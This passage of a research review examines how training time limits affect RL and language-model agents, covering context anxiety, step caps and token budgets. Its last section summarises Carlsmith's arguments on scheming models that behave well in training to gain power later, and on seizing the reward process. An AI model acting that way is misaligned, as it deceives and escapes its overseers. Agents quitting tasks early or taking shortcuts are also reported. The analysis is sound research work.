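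Each of their 1,190 problems was a description with two generators, and the agent, trained with PPO, chose one elementary move at a time. It earned 1,000 points for reaching the simplest description. On each step that did not reach it, the agent lost points equal to the current length of the words, up to 10. The agent cannot solve problems that need more moves than the limit allows, but long limits make it harder to tell which moves led to success and give the agent a much larger space to explore.

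| Fixed limit | Problems solved, out of 1,190 |
|---|---|
| 200 steps | 431 |
| 400 steps | 402 |
| 2,000 steps | 219 |

The figures for the two shorter limits come from the best agent at each. The run with 2,000 steps had not converged, so its low score partly reflects a lack of computing time, but giving the agent ten times as many steps did not help within the researchers' budget. A simple greedy search, which always continues from the shortest description found so far, could also solve every problem that the agents with the two shorter limits solved.

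The schedule ran for 100 million steps, with a time limit of 200 for the first 10 million, 400 until 25 million, 800 until 50 million and 1,200 after that. The other settings stayed the same as before. The agent could learn on easy problems first and face the difficulties of long episodes once it had some skill.

The best agent trained this way solved two problems that the greedy search had missed. Its solutions took 205 and 1,085 moves, or 195 and 381 after the researchers removed sequences of moves that cancelled out. The shortened solutions would have fitted within limits of 200 and 400, so the extra time probably helped by letting the agent make unnecessary moves on the way to a solution, rather than because the problems needed longer solutions.

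This result is encouraging for schedules but narrow. Shehper and colleagues give no total for the scheduled agent to compare with 431, and they tested on the training problems. They also did not try drawing the limit at random from the same range, which would show whether the order from short to long matters.

### Learning algorithms that know how long training will last

The clearest comparison between hidden and announced horizons comes from *meta-learning*, in which a computer searches for a good learning algorithm. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained the rule that updates an agent's network. An episode therefore corresponds to an agent's entire training run, and the horizon is the total number $N$ of steps that the agent may spend on learning.

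TA-LPG extends an existing method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in which a recurrent network reads the agent's recent experience and outputs the targets for the agent's next update. Meta-training used randomly generated grid worlds, and the length of the training run varied from task to task. LPG received no information about that length, so its horizon was random and hidden. TA-LPG also received the fraction of training completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total number of steps, $\log N$, which together determine how many steps remain.

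The researchers then used both rules to train new agents, for a range of run lengths, on grid worlds not used in meta-training and on Minigrid, a separate set of small navigation tasks. They averaged results over 5 meta-training runs and 128 test runs. Agents trained with TA-LPG finished with higher returns at every length. On one sparse-reward task, TA-LPG reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps that LPG needed. On a dense-reward task, it kept improving after LPG had levelled off.

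The agents' behaviour during training also fits a policy that adapts to its deadline. TA-LPG's agents usually performed worse at a given step in long runs than in short ones, but later surpassed the short runs' final results. In long runs they kept their actions more random for longer, which lowers reward early but gives them more to learn from. LPG is not given the time limit, and its agents reduced their randomness on the same schedule whatever the length, so a rule that suited long runs had to perform worse on short ones.

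Jackson and colleagues added a learning-rate schedule to LPG so that it took smaller steps towards the end of training, as many hand-written algorithms do. LPG's results hardly changed, and TA-LPG still outperformed it at all lengths. This suggests that TA-LPG had learned more than to reduce its step size.

Whether TA-LPG adapted to the horizon depended on how it was meta-trained. The successful version used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the update rule and judge each by the agent's return at the end of its entire run. The original LPG adjusted its rule by calculating how a short window of updates affected the agent's performance, because memory limits made it impractical to use a whole training run. TA-LPG trained this way, with the same time inputs, did worse at every length and showed no consistent adaptation to the horizon. Giving the rule the horizon is thus of little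 use if the training signal covers only a short window of updates.

LPG received neither the elapsed time nor the total time, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of counting steps from the benefit of knowing the deadline. A third version that received only the number of steps so far would correspond to the counting agent in the Last Moment problem.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave $n/N$ to another discovered algorithm, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). They left out $\log N$ because they meta-trained the new version, TA-LPO, on a single simplified video game with a single run length. Tested with three seeds on other simplified games and on simulated robots, TA-LPO significantly outperformed both LPO and PPO on a wide range of tasks. The robot runs lasted 50 million steps and the game runs 10 million. Success over this fivefold difference in length is consistent with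 the warning about fractions, because a learner can reasonably explore for the first half of its training whether that is 5 million steps or 25 million, whereas a jump or a dive takes a fixed number of steps.

TA-LPO also learned to change its updates as the end of training approaches. Early on, they favour actions that might turn out well and keep behaviour varied. By the end, they penalise risk and narrow the agent's choices, since the agent has no time left to use new discoveries. If training continued beyond $N$, the agent would start the extra time with little tendency to explore.

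### Robots and games

There is little direct evidence on how random time limits affect the policies of robots and game-playing agents. Mandal and colleagues measured learning in a small grid under matching distributions, Shehper and colleagues changed the limit on a schedule, and Jackson and colleagues varied the length of whole training runs. None of them trained the same robot once with a fixed limit and once with a random one, then compared the two resulting policies under a limit that was new to both.

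The Hopper would be a good test subject because it is already known to dive at a fixed limit of 300 steps. One group of robots could train with that limit and a clock showing the remaining time, a second with a random limit and the same clock, and a third with a hidden random limit and only a step count. All three groups should have the same average episode length and the same treatment of cut-offs, since a mismatch in either could produce a difference unrelated to randomness. Tests at 150 and 1,000 steps would then show whether the robots dive at the end of the episode, at the step where they dived in training, or not at all. The derivation predicts that robots trained with a hidden limit will dive near the top of the range if the limit is drawn uniformly, and will not dive if the chance of stopping is constant and low enough.

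## Language-model agents that stop too early or too late

Researchers have trained the same language model under different limits and observed when it stopped, which provides some of the direct evidence that is missing for robots. A language-model agent reads the task and a record of the run so far, called the transcript, then writes its next action, such as a click on a web page or a terminal command. A surrounding program, the *harness*, carries out the action and adds the result to the transcript. The run ends when the model declares the task finished or when it reaches a limit. Unlike a walking robot, a language-model agent has to decide when it has finished, and it can do so too early or too late.

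### Limits and clocks

The limit may be a cap on the number of turns, a budget of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) or the size of the *context window*, the text the model can process at once, including its own output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for its newer Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Many harnesses keep a run from hitting this limit by *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary. A full window then no longer ends the run, so an agent doesn't need to hurry to finish before the window fills.

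Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are given their remaining time in tokens. Anthropic's software inserts the size of the context window at the start. After each tool call (an action such as running a command or opening a file), it adds the number of tokens used and left, for example 35,000 and 165,000. Anthropic wrote in its notes on the Claude 4.5 models that this information helps prevent the model from abandoning tasks early. Its other models do not receive these updates, but developers can set a token budget for a task on some of them.

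Every agent also has a rough measure of elapsed time in the length of its own transcript. It can't tell from this how much time is left unless the model also has the limit, either in its input or as a habit from training.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a habit could arise. An agent has a draft answer that is right 60% of the time, and ten more steps of checking would raise this to 80%. A run that reaches its cap without an answer gets no reward. If $q$ is the chance that the cap falls during the check, an agent that checks first gives a correct answer with probability $0.8(1-q)$, so it should submit at once when $q$ is above one quarter. With a training cap of 20 steps, it should check at step 5 and submit at step 15. If it learned to recognise step 15 from the length of its transcript, it will also submit there when the cap is 100, and be right 60% of the time instead of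 80%. An agent that jumps early in the Last Moment problem makes the same mistake.

A penalty on length works differently. If training subtracts 0.03 for every step, the check loses 0.3 in penalties and gains 0.2, so the agent should skip it at step 5 as well as at step 15, whatever the cap. Changing what the agent's clock shows could help in the first case but not in this one.

### Developers' accounts of context anxiety

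Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes early stopping in Devin, the company's commercial software-writing agent. Cognition found that as Sonnet 4.5's context window filled, the model summarised its progress and rushed to finish tasks. It took shortcuts or left work incomplete even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop the behavior, so the developers repeated them at the end. They also enabled a version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but never used more than 200,000, which worked well. With 200,000 tokens used, an accurate count of the remaining tokens would then be 800,000 instead of zero. This method resembles holding ANYmal's time input at a moderate value, and its success suggests that the model was responding to the space it appeared to have left.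 A penalty for length in training would not explain why a larger window helped.

Cognition gives no figures for either remedy. It reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave precise but wrong numbers. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's documentation, according to which the software gives the model the correct number after every tool call.

An engineer at Anthropic saw the same behaviour while building a harness for coding runs that last hours. Compaction did not stop it in Sonnet 4.5, so the harness had to use *context resets*, which clear the context window and start a fresh agent with the previous agent's written handover. A reset restarts the agent's clock, as clearing a recurrent network's memory does. The handover preserves the useful information but makes the harness more complicated and adds tokens and delay.

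The next model, Opus 4.5, largely did not have this problem, and the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the case to show that assumptions built into a harness can become outdated as models improve. Neither account describes what changed in training between the two models, so they do not show whether a training limit caused the problem.

### Measuring it on a puzzle

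Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic measurements in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models from 2025 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the 270 problems ranged from 7 moves to 4,095. A panel of other language models read each model's reasoning and flagged statements that the task was too long for the space available. A failure counted as anxiety-driven if the model gave up while making such a claim.

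By this measure, context anxiety accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% by DeepSeek R1, 42% by Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% by o4 Mini, 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cognition coined the term for Sonnet 4.5, yet that model's share was among the lowest. This is probably because the puzzle requires one long answer, whereas Cognition saw the behaviour in long sessions that were filling the context window.

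After each answer, the researchers asked the same model how many tokens its solution had needed and divided this estimate by the true count. Models overestimated by about 24% in runs with context anxiety and underestimated by 19% in the others. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. The estimate came after the answer, which weakens that conclusion. A model may give a high estimate because it has just written that the task is too long, whatever made it give up.

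Another of their results does not fit the account either. Among wrong answers, those with context anxiety used more tokens than those without, but models that quit before making a real attempt would probably use fewer.

The researchers also estimated the effect on accuracy with a regression that adjusted for the model and the number of disks:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta C + \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{disks}} + \varepsilon$$

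Here $Y$ is whether the answer was correct and $C$ is whether the panel found context anxiety. When it did, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower ($\beta = -0.153$) and correct answers were 54% longer, by about 2,300 tokens. Part of the accuracy gap follows by definition, since a run that abandons the puzzle cannot be correct.

The hardest problems may also justify some caution. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a solution of 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues put the usual output limits at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a model at the lower end of that range would have only about 19,000 left for reasoning.

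To test whether the habit can change, they fine-tuned an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning from stronger models and from the model itself. They kept only reasoning that led to a correct solution and showed no context anxiety. In one version, they trained the model on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers.

| Disks | Context anxiety, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
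|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Context anxiety fell by about half, but accuracy barely improved. Out of 30 problems per size, the model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. On seven disks, most of the runs that no longer gave up still failed, so giving up was seldom what prevented a solution. The gain was larger on a transfer puzzle, finding the shortest path on a small grid, where accuracy rose from 3% to 30%. A control model trained on all correct reasoning, whether or not it showed context anxiety, reached 23% on the grid puzzle but fell to 47% on five disks.

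Igbinedion and colleagues showed that training can at least partly remove a habit of giving up. Because they did not vary any limit in training, their experiment does not show that a training limit caused the habit.

### Compressing too early

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, use the same term for a related behavior. In their harness, built at NVIDIA, the model can compact its own context by replacing any part of its transcript with a summary. The harness shows the model what share of its budget it has used and instructs it to consider compaction only at 85%. The researchers ran four recent models with budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, mostly on 90 questions that require searching a large archive of US government finance documents.

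They then removed the instruction and recorded how full the budget was when each model first compacted. At a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3's median fell from about 84% to 29% (roughly 108,000 to 37,000 tokens). At 256,000, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 83% to 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it compacted at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token budget.

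Igbinedion and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of how many tokens a task needs. Poor estimates of the space left are an unlikely cause, because the models could read how much they had used. Early compaction differs from early stopping because the agent continues with a shorter transcript, but it does lose detail. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek without the instruction scored about 8 points lower than with a harness that compacted for them, a difference of about seven answers out of 90.

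Keeping the transcript short can also help. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own transcript, and it scored slightly higher (43% versus 41%).

Another measurement is more directly about early stopping. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, the harness warned the models when they neared the limit. The other three models mostly compacted and continued, while Opus 5.5 usually returned an answer. It also scored lower at small budgets than it did when the harness handled compaction, which suggests that some of those answers came too soon.

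Devoto and colleagues point to a possible cause in Kimi K3's training. Its developers penalised overly long runs during reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to save space even when it has room. That would be an effect of a length penalty rather than a time limit. The link is only a suggestion, because Devoto and colleagues trained no models and list not knowing how the four models were trained as a limitation. Adding one sentence to the prompt moved Kimi's first compaction from 29% to 84% of the budget, so an operator can override whatever habit training produced.

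### Web agents trained with caps of 5, 10 and 20 steps

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, changed the training limit. Their agents, built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, click, type, scroll and search on web pages and finish by submitting an answer. The first experiments used WebArena, which contains working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. Most of its tasks take around six steps.

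Before any training, the researchers checked whether the agent stopped too early. Each time it declared a task finished, they prompted it to think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 24% to at least 28% on 62 test tasks. However, repeated prompting could make the agent replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

They then trained agents by reinforcement learning with a cap of 5, 10 or 20 steps and tested them with a cap of 30. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The learning rule kept the successful runs and made the actions in them more likely.

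The agent with a cap of 5 learned quickly, then got worse with further training. In the test it often stopped too early, although it had up to 30 steps. The learning rule probably explains why. A task that needs eight steps can never succeed under a cap of five, so every run the agent learned from ended with an answer by the fifth step, and none showed that taking more steps could lead to success. The short cap also left less training data, and Shen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to this.

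The agent with a cap of 20, by contrast, learned slowly. At first it treated clicking random links and the back button as routes to reward, because these actions also appeared in its successful runs. It began to recover after several rounds. The longer cap helped most on complicated sites and made little difference on simple ones.

Shen and colleagues therefore lengthened the cap during training. In round $i$ the cap was either $10 + i$ or $10 \times i$, up to a maximum of 30. The faster schedule, $10 \times i$, reached 32% success, against 30% for the slower one. It also beat the fixed cap of 20 by nearly 3 points, with 40% fewer training steps. On 62 tasks, 3 points is about two tasks, so the larger experiment deserves more weight. It used about 128,000 practice tasks for WebVoyager, a test on live websites, and 11,000 for the full WebArena.

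| Agent | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed cap of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed cap of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Cap rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a fixed cap of 30 left the agent worse on WebVoyager than no training. Its runs grew much longer early in training as it explored aimlessly. The agent trained with a fixed cap of 10 used fewer and fewer steps. With the rising cap, runs shortened at first and then lengthened once the cap went up, and the agent went back or started a new search more often.

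The agent trained with the rising cap still misjudged some tasks. It succeeded 48% of the time on Amazon, against 74% for the agent trained with a fixed cap of 10, and 45% of the time on GitHub, against 71%. Shen and colleagues found it leaving the site for a search engine when the site's own filters would have answered the question.

These experiments are the best evidence here that a training limit affects when a language-model agent stops, but they do not show how the agent decides to stop. It kept a list of all its past actions and could have counted them, or it could have learned to accept the first plausible answer. Testing the agent on the same page with a longer list of earlier actions would help distinguish these explanations.

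### Terminal agents that imitate longer or shorter runs

A similar pattern appears without reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) used supervised learning, with no reward, to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate recorded runs in which a stronger model completed tasks at a computer's command line. They trained on only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of the stronger model's responses in each run, so the limits were on tokens rather than steps. They gave each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, eight attempts.

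| Tokens per recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

With the shortest limit, the agents tended to quit early, which may again be due to the endings the student saw. Every recording ended with a completed task, but cutting at 4,096 tokens removed the endings of the longer ones. The student therefore saw the teacher finish only in short transcripts, and never saw it recover from an error late in a long run. Successes in which the agent repaired a failure rose from 61 at the shortest limit to 82 at 12,288 tokens.

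With the longest limit, the agents kept working when they no longer needed to. Successful runs took 12.7 steps on average, compared with 10.8 at 12,288 tokens, and those with a repair took 15.1 instead of 12.6. The difference is modest, and the number of successful attempts was practically the same.

Dang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Cutting recordings short leaves out the later stages of a task, while keeping more of each recording adds so many different late situations that there are few examples of each. They therefore trained first on the short beginnings of all recordings, then only on the continuations to which the partly trained model gave the highest probability. At 16,384 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using half of the continuations gave 122 and took 23% less training time. So the choice of recordings, and not only their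 length, contributed to the habit of working too long.

### Agents that receive their budget

Neither the web agents nor the terminal agents had an explicit limit in their input. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, put one there for agents that answer questions by searching. Before each search result enters the transcript, the agent learns how many tokens it has left and how long the result is:

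$$r_t = B - |C_t|$$

where $B$ is the budget and $|C_t|$ the current length of the transcript. It can then leave its history alone, summarise part of it or summarise everything. Training was by reinforcement learning, and a run earned its score only if the transcript stayed within the budget at every turn. Otherwise it earned nothing. The budget started at 8,000 tokens and tightened to 4,000.

Tests used budgets from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, up to twice the largest in training. The tasks combined up to 32 separate questions, compared with two in training. On the hardest tasks, the smaller of Wu and colleagues' two models scored 2.94 out of a possible 32 at 8,000 tokens and 2.06 at 4,000, so their description of the results as nearly unaffected by the budget is too generous. The model still did better than the best competing method, which scored 1.21 at 4,000 tokens, but it answered few of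 the questions.

Knowing its remaining budget helps an agent only if the agent can act on that information. When the researchers removed the budget from the agent's input but still let it summarise, performance dropped at every budget. An agent that could not summarise gained almost nothing from being given the budget.

They also compared three training schedules, testing each at 8,000 tokens. The tightening budget averaged 2.66 across task sizes. The agent trained with a fixed budget of 8,000 did well on pairs of questions but reached only 1.39 and 1.32 on bundles of 16 and 32, where the tightening budget reached 4.01 and 2.94. Drawing the training budget at random from 4,000 and 8,000 worked worst.

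That last result is only weak evidence against randomised limits, even announced ones, because it comes from one small model with two possible budgets, tested at only one of them. Taken with the results from the web agents and the Andrews–Curtis experiment, it suggests that the order of the limits matters as well as their range. Both Shen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues went from an easier condition to a harder one. Shen and colleagues started with short runs, which make it easier to see which actions led to success, and then lengthened the cap, while Wu and colleagues started with a large budget, which makes it easier to avoid losing information, and then tightened it.

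### Whether longer episodes lead to goals beyond the episode

Longer training episodes can make an agent persist. Whether they can also make it care about what happens after the episode is a separate question, which people have debated with arguments rather than measurements. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI system might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would need what Carlsmith calls a beyond-episode goal. He defines an episode as the period whose outcomes can affect the training updates to the model. This period may be longer or shorter than one run.

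His main argument against such goals is that training does not directly push models towards them. If episodes last a month, training can penalise a model for ignoring consequences three weeks away, but events in the distant future cannot affect its updates. A model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of something later gets a lower score, though a model with such goals might still pursue reward for strategic reasons. The same argument applies to five-minute episodes.

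Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes raise the probability somewhat. His most concrete reason is that a model's goals may depend on many habits of attention and reasoning rather than on a single component. A model trained on month-long tasks would have more practice in predicting distant consequences, and if it began to form a goal about the far future, it could use those habits to pursue it. He also has an intuition that a model shaped to care about a month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one shaped to care about five minutes, but he calls this very hazy and says he does not know how to justify it.

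A month-long episode can be dangerous even if the model's only goal is reward within that episode. Such a model would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward before the month ended.

His second case is training on short episodes for a long-term purpose. A company that wants to maximise its profit over the next year cannot run many year-long episodes, so it might reward actions that its assessors expect to raise profit. If this works, the model pursues a result beyond the episode, as its trainers intended. It may instead learn to please the assessors. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are less precise than outcomes. Assessors may not be able to tell a model that aims at profit from one that aims at profit regardless of harm to others, so they could accidentally give the model the wrong long-term goal.

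He concludes later in the report that training models to pursue long-term goals by either route makes beyond-episode goals more likely. His point about direct pressure counts against this. *New report*, the summary of his work, gives another counterargument, which is that a model that schemes has to do extra reasoning. This may lower its performance, so training could select against it.

Partial-episode bootstrapping complicates the point about direct pressure, because it gives an agent credit for being well placed to earn reward after the cut. But the credit comes from a prediction the algorithm learned from rewards inside other episodes, and nothing that happens after the cut affects it. This resembles Carlsmith's second case, with the value network as the assessor.

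Persistence is poor evidence for either side. The Hopper's steady gait carried it far past its trained limit, which can be explained without assuming it had a goal at step 900,000. An agent that keeps revising a finished piece of code may likewise be repeating what it saw in long recordings. A test would have to offer the agent some benefit after the run has ended in exchange for a lower score now. If models trained on month-long tasks accepted such trades more often than otherwise identical models trained on short ones, Carlsmith's intuition would have empirical support.
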